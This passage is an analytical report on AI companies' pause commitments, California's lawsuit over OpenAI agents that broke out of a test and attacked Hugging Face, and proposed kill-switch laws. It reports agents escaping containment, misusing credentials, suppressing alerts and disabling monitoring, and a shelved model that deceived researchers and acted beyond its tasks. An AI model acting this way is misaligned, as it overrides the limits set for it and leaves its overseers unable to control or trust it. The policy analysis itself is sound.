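Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety. He wants the court to order the company to change its practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI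 tests models could matter far more to the company than that sum.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

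These claims compete, and the case is still at an early stage. OpenAI's own account supports part of Bonta's argument, because it confirms that the company left safeguards off and that staff saw warning signs weeks ahead. It does not support the claim that staff simply ignored those signs, since they took the compromised service offline in July and repaired it. After 5 July, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents in the same kind of test would try to get out again, though not exactly which flaw they would use. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Agents had misused strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone at the company knew about this before July.

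The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a published list of the incidents. Some may have resembled the July attack, and others may have been minor. The public also cannot judge who is right about the subpoenas without seeing what the state asked for and what OpenAI sent.

OpenAI is right that other companies have this problem. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied information for a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report makes it less fair to treat OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were good enough. Uber's rivals also had unreliable self-driving software, but some of them took the precaution of keeping a second person in the car.

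### A developer that had warned of the danger

According to California, OpenAI had been warning about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years. It ran ExploitGym because it took that danger seriously, so a lack of fear cannot explain why its safeguards failed.

OpenAI's worry seems to have produced better safeguards on its products than on its experiments. That is understandable, because millions of people use the products and only a few employees used the research model. But an agent that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous to outsiders even before it goes on sale. Customers cannot see internal tests, so they could not have pressed OpenAI to turn the monitors on.

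*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety". That may be true, but neither OpenAI's August accounts nor METR's investigation shows that competitive pressure persuaded staff to keep the June test running. OpenAI would probably have lost a few days of results by stopping such a test, and it accepted a much longer delay when it paused training after the attack. The staff on call in June seem to have misjudged the danger, and they had no rule requiring them to stop when in doubt.

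The new rule addresses that mistake, but it depends on the monitors continuing to run. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

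## AI companies' promises to stop

Stopping a single test does an AI company little harm, but halting work on a whole model can set it back by months while its rivals carry on. Several frontier developers have nevertheless publicly promised to pause the training or release of a model under stated conditions. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, when no American law required one.

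### What the promises contain

A promise to stop needs a danger threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, a required response, and someone with the authority to order that response. If any of these is vague, a company can continue without breaking its promise.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

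There is no fixed test for this. Anthropic's experts weigh the evidence and write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

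The required response is the weakest part. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in only two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

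Anthropic has not promised to pause if the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. It remains free to pause in that case and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

OpenAI added its own clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

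Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is conditional too. In the February 2025 version, the company described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

OpenAI's conditions are the most useful of the three for outsiders, because they require the company to announce any relaxation publicly. But under all of these policies, each company judges whether its rivals are careful enough, and it can gain commercially by deciding that they are not.

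### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's earlier promise was much firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this requirement in February 2026.

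Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

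Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Mowshowitz still considered openly retreating from the commitments "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

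Some critics also objected that the old promise had been unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional one if that was what it meant. They are mostly right. A footnote in the old policy let the company consider weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, but the default was to pause, and Anthropic would have had to justify an exception. The new policy requires a pause only in the two situations above.

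The ambiguity of the tests is a real problem, but it does not by itself justify that reversal. Salem's operators and OpenAI's on-call staff also faced ambiguous alarms, and their new instructions were to stop when in doubt. Anthropic had done something similar when it added safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. The argument about competition is stronger, and it depends on how much a company would lose by pausing alone.

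### A threshold met in November

Nine months later, Anthropic decided that it had crossed its research threshold. In a filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told investors that it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

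On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, but news reports differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to public release and a limit on employee use. The difference matters because a model still in training can cause harm before anyone buys it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

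Amodei called the decision proactive and said the delay could be extended if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. It would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

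The announcement is evidence that a company can stop without a firm promise to. It also leaves the decision to restart entirely with Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as current on 2 December, so neither the threshold nor the delay had led it to restore the old promise.

Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. One day's price is weak evidence, especially with rumours of an encryption breakthrough circulating, but it does not suggest that investors thought six weeks would be ruinous.

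### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of any model at its highest danger level, "critical", until the company had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might be at that level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept some other work on hold and began rewriting the framework. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Outsiders could not easily check whether the new safeguards met the standard for restarting, because OpenAI had left that standard to be defined later.

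Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its tasks.

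OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on the model and the sales it might have made that autumn. It had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so this was probably a real sacrifice. But customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so one product line was delayed by about a month or two.

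Customers would also have noticed the defect. A business does not want an agent that lies about its work or opens apps without permission, so the decision made sense for both safety and profit. Holding back a model that pleased its users and endangered only other people would be a harder test.

Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale, but the tests were internal, so the public had to rely on OpenAI and press reports for the reason. Shelving a release also does not prevent a company from using the model on its own computers, where the Hugging Face attack had begun.

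### Who can check

METR, the nonprofit that investigated that attack, has also reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also argued that staff were very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, meaning harmful goals that nobody had intended to give the models. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

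Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

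This agreement is less reassuring than it first appears, because the reason METR found most convincing weakens every time Anthropic builds a more capable model. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR got much more access for a second study, published in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic recognised this about four months late.

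The public cannot easily check whether an AI company is keeping a promise to stop. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable and might even be good for safety, but it means that competition makes a promise to stop harder to verify as well as more expensive to keep.

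Since then, Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR and other organisations with "employee-like access". The evaluators could notice a secret restart much sooner than someone reading quarterly reports, but they still have no power to order a stop.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models competitive pressure as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

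A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

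With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. If the teams are level, each keeps cutting its safety below the other's until both reach zero, even if they dislike losing only slightly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and better information about rivals can each make the race more dangerous.

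Later researchers have questioned parts of this. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that teams may cut safety when they learn their rivals are close, but can feel less pressure to do so when they learn their rivals are far away. Publishing capabilities is therefore not always a mistake.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies' incentives can change, and that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, share the gains from cooperating, lose little when a rival cheats, gain little by cheating, and share the harm if nobody cooperates.

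In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues, more optimistically, that companies also compete to look responsible. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of the first one, which is some evidence for this "race to the top". But adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a pause.

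### Two companies deciding whether to stop

In a smaller example, two companies, A and B, each have a model that may be dangerous, and each must decide whether to stop. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | −1, −1 | −5, +2 |
| **A continues** | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If company B stops, company A gets −1 by stopping and +2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −5 by stopping and −3 by continuing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get −3, when they could have had −1 by stopping together. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

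Now suppose any company that continues incurs a penalty of 4. If B stops, A gets −2 by continuing, which is worse than the −1 it gets by stopping. If B continues, A gets −7 by continuing, which is worse than the −5 it gets by stopping. Each company now stops, whatever it expects the other to do, so neither incurs the penalty.

A penalty has to be greater than 3 to have this effect, and companies have to expect it to be imposed. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of detecting a company that secretly continued, a penalty of 4 would average only 2, and A would continue whenever B stopped. For a penalty of 4 to work, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75%.

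Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes keep their promises without a penalty. Each stops for as long as the other does, and resumes development permanently if the other breaks its promise. A company that breaks its promise then gains 3 points once but loses 2 in every later round, so stopping is worthwhile if each round has at least a 60% chance of being followed by another. This might work for ordinary releases, which come every few months, but not if one company expects to win permanently.

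The payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. The company that continues alone might get −2 instead of +2, because an accident would hurt it too. Each company would then stop if it trusted the other to stop, and continue otherwise. Better information about each other's conduct could be enough to get both to stop, without a penalty. The 2026 delays suggest that short stops may hurt a company less than the −5 in the table, but nobody has yet tested a year-long stop.

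Public opinion has so far only weakly penalised AI companies for dropping promises to stop. Investors bought Anthropic's shares when they began trading in November, even though more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices and a statement that month declared that it was not a safe AI company. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and the organisers cited Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

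### Attempts to stop together

The obvious solution is for the companies to agree. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. That autumn, Amodei published an essay calling for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. He still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree with each other to stop. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to delay a product, but an agreement between competitors to hold products back looks much like a cartel. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

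Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

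Public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the companies kept releasing models. But the suit may still discourage the conversation the example requires, in which each company offers to stop if the other does. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors partly avoids this problem, because Anthropic can act on what rivals publish without talking to them. It then needs strong evidence about their safety, and companies often withhold the best evidence to protect their secrets.

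Companies preparing for Y2K had the same fear of antitrust cases until Congress limited their legal risk in 1998. AI companies may not get similar help soon. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might make it legally safe for companies to share test results or agree on how to measure a danger. An agreement on when to stop training would be harder to defend, unless a government ordered the stop.

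## Laws to shut down dangerous AI

A company can withdraw a promise to stop. A law could instead require AI companies to build an override mechanism, popularly called a kill switch, and let a government order them to use it. By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, and politicians in Washington and California had proposed such laws, but none had been enacted.

### Fear of AI in autumn 2026

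The summer had been alarming. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and early in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic while warning that AI could "kill all humans", as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports. Four national polls followed:

- Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate.
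- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
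- The AP-NORC Center found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

How many people want to halt AI depends on the options pollsters give them. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose Politico's pause would probably have settled for slower development.

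Support for safety rules was much stronger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. That question at least included a drawback, though most respondents would not notice slower AI development.

Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, so these views were not just a reaction to the summer's news. But voters had no obvious way to act on their worry, because few people in AP-NORC's poll thought either party would handle AI better. A kill switch is also better suited to stopping AI agents that do harm on their own than to stopping people who use AI to do harm. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about harm by people using AI, and 33% about harm by AI agents.

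### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. Before training one of the most expensive AI models, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down. The bill also included safety plans, outside audits and a new state agency, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The shutdown requirement would have covered models in training as well as finished ones, but only copies that the developer controlled.

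Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security".

A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* summarises the duties of large developers, which include publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks but not building a kill switch. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They must also assess the risks of models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's digest, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

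California's Senate Bill 53 gives officials information but no power to stop a model. The public gets less information because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They cited the attack, but it did not prompt the bill. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

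That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would also need to have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each would have to be able to:

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces its output
- end users' access
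- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would verify this by audit or inspection.

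A company would have 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI's agents spread from one of Hugging Face's servers to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so a report filed on time could still arrive two weeks after agents had spread that far.

The bill might not have covered the July attack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and that the agents had left that environment, but lawyers could argue about this for months. Without an exception for tests, companies would have to report every simulated disaster, but Congress could limit the exception to tests that stay contained.

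The draft does not require drills or proof tests. Companies must "maintain a technical capability", but the government would not check whether a shutdown worked until it had ordered one. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovery. Companies could therefore look for faults without being penalized for those they fixed in time, but the draft has no penalty for failing to look.

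The fines are up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would be severe for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine with less than four hours' revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to force a company to comply, which would probably worry one of that size more than the fine.

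In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In January he joins the Democratic leadership that will set the House's agenda, which should improve the bill's chances there. President Trump, who would have to sign it or let it become law, opposes slowing AI development.

### California tries again

On 18 September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch. Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm, which makes this the clearest case of fear moving a politician towards supporting one. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028.

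Of these measures, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) comes closest to a proof test, but it only requested advice on a kill switch "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation. It created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

The agencies' recommendations came out two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as release, so the state could act on a dangerous model before anyone sold it. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

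None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The independent checkers will take longer, since California has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for applicants.

Congress could also block the new rules. The FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would have barred states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stronger state protections, but had not published the new text by late November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

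### Europe's stop button

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to let people oversee them. Those overseers must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

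Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. European lawmakers have moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

A general-purpose model does not count as high-risk just because it is powerful. A different article lets the European Commission require a company to limit the availability of such a model on the European market or withdraw it. The company could still run the model on its own computers.

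| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a stop | What would stop | Tests of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Mainly the developer | Training, and copies the developer controls | Outside audits |
| Senate Bill 53 | In force | Nobody under this law | Nothing | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Secretary of homeland security | A large commercial system, or some users' access to it | None before an order |
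| California's recommendations | Awaiting legislation | The state | Dangerous models, in an emergency | Verified shutdown plans |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, with the duty facing postponement | People whom the system's user puts in charge | One high-risk system | No regular drills |

### What stopping a model involves

A frontier model usually runs as many identical copies in several data centres, and customers reach it over the internet. To stop it completely, staff would have to:

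1. Close the gateways that accept customers' requests, including those of cloud companies that resell the model.
2. End the jobs running in every data centre, and turn off the software that restarts jobs after a failure.
3. Cancel the passwords and other credentials that agents use to reach outside systems.
4. Find and stop the copies that employees use for research and tests.
5. Check that nothing is still running.

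Tools already exist for some parts of shutting down AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, which sells the product, claims that its order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

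A developer can take the first step, withdrawing a leading model from all its customers, and later reverse it, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

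Finding every internal copy of a model is harder. OpenAI discovered one more version of its research model running nine days after it had stopped the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. An agent also cannot plan anything new without its model, but ordinary programs it has already started on other people's computers can keep running.

A company could test a shutdown by closing one data centre at a time while the others handle its customers. That would reveal a broken control or a job that restarts itself, but not what happens when all the data centres close and customers have nowhere else to go.

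### Downloaded models and the power supply

None of these steps works on copies the developer does not control. Some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer can take down the original file but cannot delete other people's copies. A thief who stole the weights would also not obey an order. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models that companies offer through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", so it might not cover a company that only publishes weights.

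People often suggest cutting off an AI system's electricity if nobody at the company can or will stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully. Officials would first have to find where the system was running. Many data centres also have backup power, which kept some of them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, they expect that the realistic way to get one would be through the courts.

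In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, Axios reports. Officials could then stop a system by withholding the licence, without sending a command that the system might block. This could also stop downloaded models, but only those running on the new chips. It would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the licences, including any hacker who got hold of them.

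### Customers who depend on the model

The more useful a model is, the more harm switching it off does. A hospital or power company that relies on it might lose a service at the same moment as thousands of others. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. They would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

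These alternatives affect how soon an official should be willing to act. Suppose that a shutdown costs customers *C*, that it prevents harm *H* if the danger is real, and that the danger is real with probability *q*. The shutdown is worth ordering if *qH* is greater than *C*, or

*q* > *C*/*H*.

If the shutdown costs $200 million and a real emergency would do $10 billion of harm, officials should act once they think the chance of a real emergency is above 2%. If customers have backups that cut the cost to $40 million, the threshold falls to 0.4%. But an earlier version of the model is a poor backup if it has the same fault, and another company's model may not be able to take so many new customers at once.

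### Objections to a government switch

A government could use a kill switch to punish a company it disliked. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a law it had historically used against companies from hostile countries. A federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*.

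The AI Kill Switch Act has some protection against this. The secretary must report each order to Congress, and the company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in effect while the secretary reconsiders, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. An order that took effect immediately but lapsed after a week unless a court extended it would still work in an emergency and would be harder to abuse.

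The government would still have power to act if the bill were rejected, as the Commerce Department's order in June showed. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government already had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A good statute could therefore limit political misuse as well as permit a shutdown.

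The proposals are still vague. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal draft is fairly clear about who would use it, but much less precise about what counts as a loss of control. Its definition covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a minor error, such as an agent tidying the wrong folder. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the secretary would have wide discretion to decide what that means.

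*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, argues that leaving shutdown decisions to companies would be too slow. A developer that noticed a danger in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. The delay was worse in July because Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. A government switch would not have helped until someone found that out.

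The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. For example, a hostile state could take over the switch and turn off services that much of the country uses. This is a strong argument against a single button in Washington, but a weaker one against the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the government sends an order and the company's own staff carry it out. Those staff could question a forged order, though this would cause some delay. Hackers could still target each company's controls, but companies need some way to stop their own models with or without a law.

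### How far the laws reach

Public fear of AI has largely led to pressure for protection, the first of the four links. Most Americans want AI companies to meet safety standards, and Newsom's reversal suggests that politicians have noticed.

Efforts to require a shutdown switch for AI have produced mostly proposals. Senate Bill 53 is in force but doesn't require a switch. The federal bill and California's recommendations would require one, but neither is law. Europe has written a stop button into law, but the requirement covers a different set of systems and lawmakers have moved to delay it. Some developers can already withdraw a model from customers, as Anthropic did in June, but they can do so because they run a commercial service.

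California's plan would strengthen the third link the most, because someone outside the company would check the switch. If legislators drop the outside check to win votes, the resulting kill switch law could leave every company to judge its own switch. A faulty switch could then go unnoticed until the first emergency, as the wiring faults in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer did.

These measures give the least attention to the fourth link, acting in time. None clearly requires company staff and officials to rehearse a shutdown together, including how they would reach each other at night and what hospitals would use in place of the AI. The federal draft would let officials act only after an incident, and they might not hear of it for two weeks.

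## What the cases have in common and where they differ

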